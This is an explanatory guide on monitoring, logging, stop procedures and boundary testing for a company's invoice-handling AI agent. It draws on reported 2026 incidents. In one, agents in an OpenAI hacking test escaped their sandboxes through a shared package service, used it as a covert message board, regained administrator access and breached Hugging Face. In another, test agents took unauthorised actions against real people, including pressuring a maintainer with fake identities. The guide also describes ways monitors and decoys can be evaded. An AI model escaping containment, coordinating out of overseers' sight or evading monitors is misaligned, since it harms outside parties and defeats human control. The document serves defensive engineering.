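Every entry needs the run's identifier and a time from a common clock, or staff can't put the entries in order. The company should also store the identifiers that the model provider assigns to each request and response. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that monitors customers' agents and can alert the customer to a problem. The customer uses these identifiers to find the affected work, such as an invoice, in its own records.

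### Keeping the logs trustworthy

The six agencies advise giving agents no write access to logs, which rules out adding entries as well as changing them. An agent that can add entries could hide an important one among thousands of others, or forge a record of a phone call to a supplier. The harness, proxy and accounting system should send their entries to a separate store, under accounts that can add entries but can't edit or delete them. The store will still contain text that outsiders wrote, including any hidden instructions, so an AI model that reads the logs is exposed to prompt injection too.

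The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) regards logging systems as "a security-critical capability" because an attacker who compromises them can prevent detection and corrupt evidence, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. CISA also warns against keeping the only lasting copy of logs in an analytics platform, which can lose detail when it processes them on arrival. The baseline for US federal agencies is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. For the invoice agent, a year is a reasonable minimum, because a malicious note in its memory may take effect long after it arrives.

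The harness may have bugs, and it records only what passes through it, so it can miss a connection that a script tries to open. The company should therefore compare the harness's log with those of the proxy, the broker and the accounting system after every run. If the harness recorded 40 successful requests for payment drafts but the accounting system contains 41 new drafts, the extra one could have come from a retry after a lost confirmation, or from another program using the agent's token. If there are only 39, the harness recorded a success that never happened. A simple script can find either mismatch for a person to investigate.

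Sensitive data also builds up in logs. Each sandbox holds one invoice, but at 400 a day, 25 days of logs would contain the prices and bank details from 10,000 invoices. The logs may also contain credentials that a service repeated in its response. Invented test records avoid most of this, but only until the agent handles real invoices.

Removing every account number from the logs would protect suppliers, but staff could no longer check whether the agent used the right one. The everyday copy of the logs could replace each number with a fingerprint computed using a secret key, so that staff can tell whether two numbers match without seeing either. If the fingerprints were computed without a key, anyone could compute the fingerprints of likely account numbers and look for a match. The full records can stay in a store that few people can open, and the store should record who opens it.

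### Ways to detect trouble

A rule-based alert responds to a specific event, such as a request to release a payment or an attempted connection from the script sandbox. The script sandbox permits no connections, so any attempt is worth investigating, though some will be harmless, such as a library checking for updates as it starts. Rules miss anything nobody thought to write down, including a draft that passes every check but would pay a supplier for goods that never arrived.

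Anomaly detection compares the agent's behaviour with its past behaviour. It could flag an agent that normally reads one purchase order per invoice but has just read 300, even if no rule forbids this. But a newly built agent has little past behaviour to compare against, and every update may change what is normal. The end of the financial year might set off dozens of false alarms. Anomaly detection can also miss a problem that grows slowly, or one that was already there when the company collected its examples of normal behaviour.

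Decoys are resources that no legitimate task needs, like the files described earlier that revoke an agent's token when it opens them. A fake supplier record or a password that works nowhere could be decoys in the invoice agent's environment. False alarms should be rare, although an agent that searches a whole folder might open a decoy by accident. Decoys will not detect an agent that misuses only the records it is supposed to use, and a capable model may recognise and avoid them.

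A second model can examine a whole run and judge whether the agent's actions fit the task, a judgment that is hard to express in rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a short piece of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the agent's tool calls, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

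A company that rents its model usually can't inspect the model's internal activity, but it can copy the staged design by running a check that uses little compute on every tool call and a more intensive review on the few that look suspicious. It should rely mainly on what the agent did, because written reasoning can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes an earlier OpenAI finding that monitoring reasoning doesn't eliminate all misbehaviour and "can cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has said that a model's reasoning doesn't always accurately reflect its motives.

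Model-based monitoring is nevertheless standard among the leading AI companies. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that these companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models in testing, because there is too much data for people to read (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. An invoice agent produces far less data, so its company can also have people read a sample of runs, including some that raised no alert.

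### False alarms and missed cases

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 invoices lead to bad drafts, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad drafts and 1% of the good ones. It will raise about 109 alerts, of which 9 (one in 12) are real. Over 25 working days, that is four or five alerts a day, which a small team can check. If the monitor flags 5% of good drafts instead, the team will get about 20 alerts a day, and only one in 57 will be real. People who see so many false alarms may well stop looking closely, as users do with approval prompts.

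This happens in ordinary security work too. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports on two simulated attacks by CISA. Datapath, an IT vendor, writes that noise had become normal in one of the monitoring systems involved. It also criticises teams that collect events from many systems without defining which alerts require action.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody knows about them. Testers can estimate them by planting known failures. If they slip 20 bad drafts into a week's runs and the monitor flags 14, it has missed 30% of them. Open Security Architecture, which publishes security design patterns, recommends continuously tracking misses in simulated attacks, the number of alerts and the share of alerts that analysts confirm. A sudden drop in alerts could mean that the monitor has stopped receiving data or that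 something is evading it.

### The stop procedure

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training environment reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the network filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually.

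A stop procedure for the invoice agent would have five steps:

1. **Halt the model's output.** The gateway to the model provider refuses further requests from the run, so the agent can't choose any new actions.
2. **Cut the network.** A firewall outside the sandbox blocks all its traffic, including connections that are already open. A script that is already running doesn't need the model and would otherwise carry on.
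3. **Revoke the credentials.** The broker stops adding tokens to the agent's requests, and the mail and accounting systems reject any token they have already accepted. Otherwise, a ten-minute token could outlast the stop.
4. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff freeze the sandbox, save its files and memory, and copy the logs to the restricted store.
5. **Destroy the sandbox.** Someone first confirms that the saved copies are readable.

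A single command should carry out the first three steps, at the same time if possible. It should also freeze any queued emails and pending payment drafts, because these can cause harm after the agent has stopped.

Some features that are useful in normal operation interfere with stopping an agent. The environment deletes each sandbox after its invoice, so the stop command has to suspend automatic deletion to preserve the evidence. Kubernetes may restart a container that exits, and a harness may retry a failed request. OpenAI advises customers not to retry automatically after its monitoring blocks a workflow.

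Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI monitors customers' agents while they work, so an action may be complete before the monitoring identifies a concern. OpenAI cautions that a successfully registered pause doesn't confirm that execution has stopped, and tells customers to check this themselves. After every stop, someone should compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do, and correct the records where necessary.

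Responders to ordinary break-ins sometimes have a reason to wait before acting. According to a joint government advisory summarised in Security Magazine, acting too early can alert intruders, who then change their tactics. The advisory also lists failure to preserve logs as a common mistake. There is little reason to delay stopping an agent in a disposable sandbox, because the logs are already stored outside it and a snapshot can capture the remaining evidence. If the evidence suggests that a person has stolen real company credentials, the security team may still want to investigate quietly before locking that person out, but it can stop the agent in the meantime.

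### How OpenAI's central stop works

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping model jobs across the company's research infrastructure. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, explains how this works. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop. When that job next requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The delay can reach 35 seconds because the software briefly stores recent permissions to save work, and OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

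If Control Room fails, or someone turns it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until the service recovers. Engineers call this "failing closed". An attacker therefore can't keep an agent running by disabling the stop system, but a fault in Control Room also interrupts legitimate work, which is easy to accept in a test environment. The refusal doesn't depend on whether each researcher built a stop function into their own program, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

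The 35 seconds begin only when someone or something orders the stop. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detected concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. If both steps took the full time, the agent could keep running for an hour before staff ordered the stop. An invoice agent that handles 400 invoices in eight hours would process 50 in that hour, but usually none or one in 35 seconds.

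The alert on 20 September came well within the 30-minute target, so faster alerts would have helped less than a stop that worked. OpenAI's monitoring can now pause a job directly in serious cases. A company could do the same for events with few innocent explanations, such as a script reaching the internet from a sandbox with no permitted connections, and let a person decide what to do about ambiguous ones.

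### Who may order a stop

The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* advises organisations to settle in advance which protections act automatically and who may act without waiting for approval. It cites one security firm's finding that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes in 2025 to move beyond the first system they reached, so an organisation that needs half an hour to find the right manager may be too late. Datapath reports that staff at one organisation in CISA's exercises lacked standard escalation procedures and the authority to resolve questions of ownership quickly.

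The person on duty may have the authority to stop a test but decide not to. Before the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. The written rule should therefore list events that require a stop, even if the person on duty thinks there is an innocent explanation.

For the invoice agent, any tester, any member of the accounts team and the security staff on duty should be able to order a stop without proving that something is wrong. An unnecessary stop delays a few invoices, which is much less harmful than a fraudulent payment. Restarting the agent should be harder. Johnson reports that new US guidance calls for executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. Executives can set the rules for pausing beforehand and approve the restart, so the person on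 duty never has to find an executive before stopping the agent.

### Why the stop needs rehearsing

OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in September, but it didn't work when the company needed it. A drill can expose such a fault while nothing is at stake. Testers could start a harmless run in which a script contacts a test server every second and the agent regularly reads an order. They would then send a stop command and measure the time until the model's last output, the last message to the server and the last request that the accounting system accepted. These times should come from the systems' own logs, because a control panel may show "stopped" when it has only sent the command.

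Some drills should take place at night, with the usual expert absent, or with the stop system switched off to check that it fails closed. At least one drill should continue to the end, with staff using only the saved evidence to explain what the agent did. If they can't, the company needs to record more. It should repeat the drills after changes to the harness, credentials or network, since any of these could break the stop system.

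### The October 2026 US practices

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for AI. The table groups the ten practices by stage, with examples of how the invoice agent's company could apply them.

| Stage | Practices | For the invoice agent |
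|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organisation and staff | Narrow permissions, a stop command and regular drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Alerts, and planted failures to test them |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down unwanted activity | Saved logs and snapshots, and a full stop |
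| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | Repairs and new tests before a restart |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | Calls to affected suppliers, and reports where appropriate |

The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. Most of the advice would also suit much simpler agents. For example, the agencies recommend a written policy for responding to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it automatically. Johnson reports that the agencies also caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems.

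The guidance defines a control incident more narrowly than an invoice company would want. The agent must have taken significant actions that compromised its operator's limits, without being directed to by the operator or an attacker. If a hidden instruction in an invoice causes the agent to draft a fraudulent payment, the agencies count the action as instructed, so it isn't primarily a control incident. The company should write its own severity criteria that cover both undirected actions and those caused by an attacker, because the loss is the same. The guidance also defines near-misses as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't result in one. The company could count some requests that its policy check refused as near-misses, such as an attempt to release a payment, and investigate them before a gap in the rules allows a similar request.

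Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does recommend coordinating with affected parties and giving them a channel to report incidents, but it is addressed to the organisations that run the agents, and they don't have to follow it. If someone else's agent enters a company's systems, the company may have no logs of the agent's reasoning and no way to stop it, so it depends on the operator to detect the problem and tell the company. The criticism is therefore fair about the practices' lack of legal force, even if the advice is sound.

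If an agent that handles invoices revealed a supplier's prices to a competitor, the supplier couldn't see the company's logs and might never learn of the leak unless the company told them. Before the agent sends its first real email, the company should decide who will contact an affected supplier and how soon, and give suppliers a phone number that reaches someone who can order the agent stopped.

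## How test environments failed in 2026 and how to check that one holds

During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. As an outsider to the test, Hugging Face needed a warning, but it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, three days before an alert led OpenAI staff to the cause. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI agent system was responsible but not which model powered it.

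The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such work to measure everything the models could do. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The service that every sandbox could reach

OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that each run had its own container and that separate controls governed the network. The containers had no direct internet access. Agents requested software packages from an internal package service, which could fetch them from the internet. Many runs used the same credential for this service, which let them both read and write files.

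The shared credential weakened the isolation before anyone exploited a flaw. Many runs logged in to the package service as the same user, so the service couldn't tell them apart. In May, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to exchange information. Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that a store everyone can write to is a message board, even if nobody intended it to be.

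The agents then found flaws in the package service and used it to reach the internet. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through the package service.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team notices some forbidden access |
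| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects network scanning | On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic overloads the package service | Staff find that agents control the service, take it offline and revoke credentials |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume with a rebuilt service | — |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI doesn't detect it at the time |
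| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity linked to the package service | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and connects them to Hugging Face the next day |

### Warnings and repairs that fell short

The staff who investigated the June alert correctly concluded that agents were using the package service both to communicate and to reach further into the network, but they still advised letting the run continue. They may have thought that scanning was normal in a hacking test. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

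The July repair removed the shared credential from new runs and closed the flaws that staff knew about. It kept the basic design, in which the sandboxes could reach a service that had access to the internet. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the message board was. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart, and they soon built a new message board.

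The clean-up was incomplete too. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used it to regain administrator access. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. A company can stop everything quickly only if it knows everything that is running. Staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version.

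OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, and a page only helps if someone acts on it. The June alert did not prevent the breach, though it came two weeks earlier.

### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected environment and began rebuilding the environment on the assumption that any one part might fail. High-risk and untrusted model code must now run in virtual machines. The sandbox and the cluster of machines around it have independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing any shared services that sandboxes can still reach. High-risk runs may not reach the internet, even indirectly, and those that need web content may use only a cached service.

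The two network layers need to be independent because, if they take their rules from the same file, one mistake in it opens both. OpenAI also wants to prevent a sandbox, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits.

These changes delayed training. In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

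OpenAI also tested how much the instructions and harness affected the model's behaviour. The ExploitGym agents had worked with short, generic instructions. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness of Codex could cut the tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the baseline. For example, a hypothetical baseline of 10 in every 100 runs would fall to fewer than one in 1,000.

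A drop of that size is good news for companies that deploy finished products, although the developer measured it in early experiments on one benchmark. A company that writes its own harness can't assume the same benefit. One run in 1,000 is still too many if the agent does 400 tasks a day and nothing outside the model limits the damage.

### A new kind of threat or an ordinary mistake

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. It argues that organisations should stop assuming a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, because agents can persist across tasks, share discoveries and combine weaknesses that look minor on their own.

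Horatau, a security engineer, considers the incident a familiar kind of operational failure. Designers of web browsers and other sandboxes have long assumed that someone will eventually break in, so they limit what an intruder can reach next. OpenAI put a model that was good at finding flaws into an environment where every agent could reach the same networked component. Horatau thinks most of what OpenAI presents as the models' capability came from the models and their environment together.

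The evidence for the second view is strong. The message board did not depend on a flaw, and staff had two chances to stop the agents before the breach. On 19 July, agents also used an already public flaw in the Linux kernel to break out of a container on to the host machine. Even OpenAI's remedies are mostly conventional: separation, fewer permissions and monitoring.

But the agents also found flaws that nobody had reported, and they needed only about a day to get past the repair. A careless design that might have held for years with human employees failed after a few weeks with these agents. Both accounts lead to much the same test environment design, but engineers have less time to fix mistakes than they are used to.

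### The September pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In that run, the model reached an outside chatbot and the automatic shutdown failed. A month earlier, OpenAI had described stricter network isolation that it was still introducing.

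OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the next step, an offline environment for training and evaluating frontier models. The company also had its strongest models attack the boundaries. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. OpenAI was looking for failures this time, but they were the same three kinds as in July, which suggests that moving to virtual machines isn't enough for models this capable.

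### An open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given its agents open internet access, so they didn't need to escape. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers events from 25 to 28 July. AISI was comparing two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking, and it had disabled the model developers' filters against cyber misuse.

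In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

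The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. Two of the actions came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. That is about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers are small and come from one unusual test, so they are weak evidence of how either model behaves elsewhere.

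AISI gives several causes. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. But some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

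The institute responded much faster than OpenAI had in June. General security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and terminated every run within an hour of the alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute disabled access to the tested models for all users later that day. But the monitoring wasn't designed to follow the test as it ran, and the behaviour had begun up to three days earlier.

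The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised to limit internet access more tightly, monitor each run as it happens, and review how it designs tests. On 1 October, it announced that it had made these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most evaluation work. Staff now have to justify internet access for each evaluation. They also check that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

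### What applies to an office agent

Both incidents happened during cybersecurity tests that used reduced safeguards and models that were very good at hacking. OpenAI's agents were also allowed far more reasoning than customers' agents usually are, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. An invoice agent has an easier job, normal safeguards and a shorter run, so the rates from these incidents can't be used to predict how often it would misbehave.

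Horatau thinks most mid-size organisations would recognise the design weaknesses in their own systems. For example, a company that builds a package store for its agents may well give every sandbox the same login, since that is the simplest way to make installation work.

The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online documents it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. The agent was a research model without the safeguards of a finished product, but the task was ordinary office work.

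Impossible tasks seem particularly dangerous. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests. These 198 make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Harder tasks might produce more discussion anyway, so the figures don't prove that impossibility was the cause. Even so, an invoice agent needs a permitted way to give up, such as passing the invoice to a person, and testers should score that as a success.

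The same weakness matters even if an office agent's model behaves as intended, because a tampered library in the script sandbox could misuse a shared package store just as OpenAI's agents did.

### Checks for the invoice agent's boundary

The table lists checks that the invoice company could run in its own test environment, using only invented data and systems that it owns.

| Check | Trial | Result needed |
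|---|---|---|
| The policy has loaded | Start a new session and read back the rules in force | They match the approved version |
| The sandbox can't reach forbidden destinations | Contact a test server that the company owns | The server receives nothing, and staff get an alert |
| The agent can't read forbidden files | Try to open a decoy file through every tool | Each tool refuses, and no outgoing traffic contains the file's text |
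| Shared services do their own authorisation | Send a request with no credential, then one with another run's credential | The service refuses both |
| Runs can't exchange messages | Try to leave a marker in a shared service, then look for it from a second sandbox | The second sandbox can't find it |
| Controls fail closed | Switch off the policy check in a disposable environment | No tool call goes through |
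| Alerts reach someone | Set off a harmless alert without notice | The person on duty responds and follows the written rule |
| The stop works | Run a full stop drill | Other systems receive nothing more from the agent |
| The clean-up is complete | Plant a fake key, rebuild the environment and search for the key | The key is gone, and old credentials no longer work |

Most of these checks take a few minutes once someone has written the scripts. It is harder to make sure that a pass means the environment holds.

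#### Policies that exist but don't apply

A company's policy for its AI agents can be well written and still not be enforced. On 25 September 2026, GitHub released a tool that checks the settings file companies use to control their Copilot coding agents. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* quotes GitHub's explanation that malformed files and unsupported settings "can prevent policies from being enforced". Convective, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, also advises customers to confirm from a new agent session which rules loaded.

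GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) explains that every setting in Copilot's managed settings file is optional, so a file that accidentally leaves out an important rule may still pass validation. Copilot fetches the file when a user signs in and refreshes it hourly, so someone who tests an existing session right after a change may be testing the old rules.

The policy also has to cover every place where the agent runs. GitHub (2026) describes any client outside a company's policy as a gap. GitHub's local sandbox for the Copilot app correctly stops with an error if it can't start. But according to Convective, it doesn't cover cloud sessions or remote hosts. The invoice agent may run in a restricted cloud environment during tests and then on a developer's laptop when something needs fixing. The company should either apply the same limits to the laptop or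 keep real credentials and data off it.

#### Refusals that prove too little

It is better to test the boundary with an ordinary script that tries to open a forbidden folder or contact a blocked site, run in the agent's sandbox under the agent's identity. Convective suggests asking the agent to make the attempt, but a well-behaved model may decline, which leaves the boundary untested. The attempt should also be repeated through each of the agent's tools, since some products restrict only certain tools.

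The test also needs a permitted request alongside each forbidden one. If the sandbox's network is broken, the forbidden requests will fail and the test will look like a success. A permitted request that goes through shows that the network is working.

Two layers of protection need separate tests. When both are on, a forbidden request fails if either works, so the other could have been useless for months without anyone noticing. In a disposable environment with no real data, testers can switch off the sandbox's own rule and confirm that the outer firewall still blocks the request, then switch the rule back on and test it with the firewall off.

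An error message when an agent tries to read a forbidden file doesn't prove that the file stays inside the sandbox. *AI Agent Governance*, by Roy and Narang, describes a researcher's tests of Grok Build, a coding agent. The program around the agent uploaded the user's code repository in the background, including files the agent had been told not to read. In one test with a 12 GB repository, about 5.1 GiB had left the machine when the researcher stopped recording. In later tests, the uploads were switched off. Roy and Narang were writing on Docker's blog about Docker's products, but the example applies to any vendor's agent. The surrounding software may upload a file even if the model never reads it, so testers should put recognisable fake secrets in the forbidden files and search the outgoing traffic for them.

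#### Trust in shared services

GitLab, which makes software development tools, warned in September about package proxies on sandbox allowlists. Daily AI in Testing Briefing's *Zero-Trust Agent Sandbox Validation* (2026) reports that GitLab had analysed a case in which a model escaped through such a proxy. The briefing recommends making sure that every permitted service requires narrow credentials and checks each caller's permissions itself, rather than accepting a request merely because it came from the sandbox.

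OpenAI's package service did require a login, so a login is not enough. Each run needs its own read-only credential.

Even good authorisation depends on the service's software working correctly. OpenAI's agents used a flaw to turn an ordinary credential into administrator access, and a check for known problems wouldn't have found that flaw. Testers can therefore assume that an attacker has already taken over the service, run a harmless script on the package store's own machine, and record what it can reach. The script should not be able to reach the internet or the accounting system.

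#### Alerts that people explain away

An alert drill usually measures how quickly someone responds. OpenAI's staff responded to an alert in June, investigated competently and still made the wrong decision. A useful drill therefore includes an event with a plausible innocent explanation. For example, a script in the invoice agent's offline sandbox might try to contact an address that looks like a software update server. The person on duty passes by stopping the run before looking for an explanation.

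OpenAI is now writing such rules, with severity levels that determine who must respond and who may pause a run. The triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The invoice company can copy these two almost unchanged.

#### When to repeat the checks

A pass shows only that the environment held on the day of the test. OpenAI notes that gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks, none of which looks like a security change to the person making it. The company should rerun the automated checks every night and after any change to the harness, the network or a shared service. It can save the stop drill and the full rebuild for larger changes.

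These checks compare the environment with its intended rules, so they can't find a bad rule that someone chose deliberately. On 7 July 2026, AISI published an account of an exercise in which its engineers used frontier models to search the institute's research platform for misconfigurations. AISI's incident began less than three weeks later, through a connection that staff had deliberately opened. For each connection the invoice agent may use, the company should record why the agent needs it and who approved it, and review that reason whenever it changes the model.

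## Granting access in stages

After testing the environment and how the agent behaves with invented suppliers, a company still has to decide what the agent may do with real ones. Granting full access at once would rely heavily on the tests being realistic, so most published advice is to widen access in steps and narrow it again after a failure.

### What the six agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deploying an agent in phases, with a little more access and independence in each. People should keep overseeing the agent and understanding what it does as its independence grows. The organisation should also keep evaluating the agent and use the results to decide when to widen its scope and when to take access away. The agencies want designs that prevent an agent approved for low-risk work from moving on to riskier work by itself.

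The joint guidance also sets a strict limit on how far the phases may go. Organisations should never grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, but to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), was last modified in September and still contains the strict limit.

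The limit exists partly because the agencies don't fully trust the tests. They write that many evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly capture real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". If so, a long run of good results is a weak reason to give an agent access to something whose loss would seriously harm the company. The agencies advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until the methods improve.

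Taken literally, this limit rules out much of the invoice agent's job, because bank details are sensitive and drafting payments isn't obviously low-risk. But the agencies also explain how to require human approval for high-impact actions, which would hardly be necessary if agents did only harmless work. The limit is probably best treated as the default, and a company that goes beyond it should do so knowingly and write down why.

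The agencies' advice isn't law. The EU AI Act will require testing, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Once those rules apply, Article 9 will require providers to test these systems against measures they have set in advance, before putting them on the market or into service. The high-risk list includes recruitment but not processing supplier invoices, so an agent that ranks job applicants would probably need these tests.

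### Organisations that grant more

Many organisations already go further than the agencies advise. Anthropic says that the ten largest Fortune 500 banks use its Claude models, and Barclays runs 120,000 client emails a day through Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026). A bank's client emails are sensitive. The bank BNY calls the effect of its AI investment on clients "measurable" (Ni, *BNY*, 2026). These reports suggest wide use and satisfied executives, but they don't show how often the systems fail.

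IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's digital regulator, describes how Dayos, a company that sells an agent platform for business software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of tickets without an engineer, including password resets and access requests. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

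The change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rate, and Dayos has a product to sell. Dayos's scoring treats password resets as fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of automated tickets every two weeks. But an attacker who talks the agent into resetting someone else's password could do damage that another reset wouldn't undo, such as stealing files, well before the next audit.

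Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, makes the case for broad access more directly. It runs 26 internal agents across almost all its functions and gives them as much information as possible so that they can coordinate between teams. For example, the agents can warn engineers that a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign, which an agent with narrow access couldn't do. However, when the company built its first agent for outsiders, it gave it a separate, curated set of data and had staff vet each message before the agent saw it. The invoice agent works inside the company but reads mail from strangers, so it needs the same kind of precautions as an agent for outsiders.

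Large US banks similarly let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reports that BNY and DBS restrict what their agents can do even in back-office work.

The organisations with documented results do use agents for sensitive work, but most withhold the most dangerous actions, much as the agencies would want. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Less careful organisations may be more typical, however. In a 2026 survey by Deloitte, 74% of respondents expected their companies to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027, but about 80% of the organisations lacked mature controls, such as clear rules on which decisions need human approval.

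### Stages in published practice

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets out four levels of autonomy. At the first, the agent only reads and reports. At the second, it recommends actions and carries them out only after a person approves. At the third, it acts within set limits and tells people what it did. At the fourth, it works independently within an approved area. An agent must spend at least two weeks at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third.

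The framework starts with real data, but the six agencies recommend testing in a sandbox first. Together, these sources and the case studies describe five stages.

| Stage | Published example |
|---|---|
| Stand-in systems only | Google and Singapore's government tried out browser-operating agents, partly in a staging environment |
| Real data, read-only | A healthcare IT team's agent summarised data and flagged problems for two weeks |
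| Suggestions only | Bank of Singapore's agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth, and staff decide |
| Limited writes with approval | Dayos's agent repairs a connection after an engineer signs off |
| Wider use within fixed limits | Dayos's agent resets passwords without an engineer |

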